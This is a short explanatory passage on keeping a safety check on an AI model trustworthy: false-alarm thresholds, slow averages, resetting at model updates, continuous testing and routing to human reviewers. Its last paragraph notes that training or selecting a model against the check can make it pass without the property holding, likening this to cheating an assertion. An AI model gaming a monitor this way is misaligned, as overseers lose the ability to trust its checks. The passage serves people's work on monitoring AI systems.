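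The assistant's false-alarm rate was 0.66%, so the company might withdraw the check if the average rises above 1%. But an average over a long period reacts slowly. If the rate jumped to 2% after 90 normal days, with equal traffic each day, the average would not pass 1% until the 31st day after the jump. Restarting the average at each model update avoids this delay for changes caused by the update. Testing the rule every day also gives it many chances to raise an alarm by accident. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that can run continuously while controlling its own false-alarm rate.

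Reviewers' decisions on alarms can supply the labels for a rule about false alarms, but a rule about detection needs the fixed test set and samples of requests that raised no alarm. If the check fails either rule, the assistant's routing code still sends most high-stakes requests to a reviewer. A company that relies on the probe alone would have to keep using the old model until it had a working check for the new one.

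Even a check that passes all these tests deserves less trust if its results were used to train or select the model, because this can make the check pass without making the property true. A programmer can cheat an assertion too, for example by recalculating the balance from the lists just before the program tests the invariant, which then holds regardless of any earlier error. But this takes a line of code, which a colleague can find and question.
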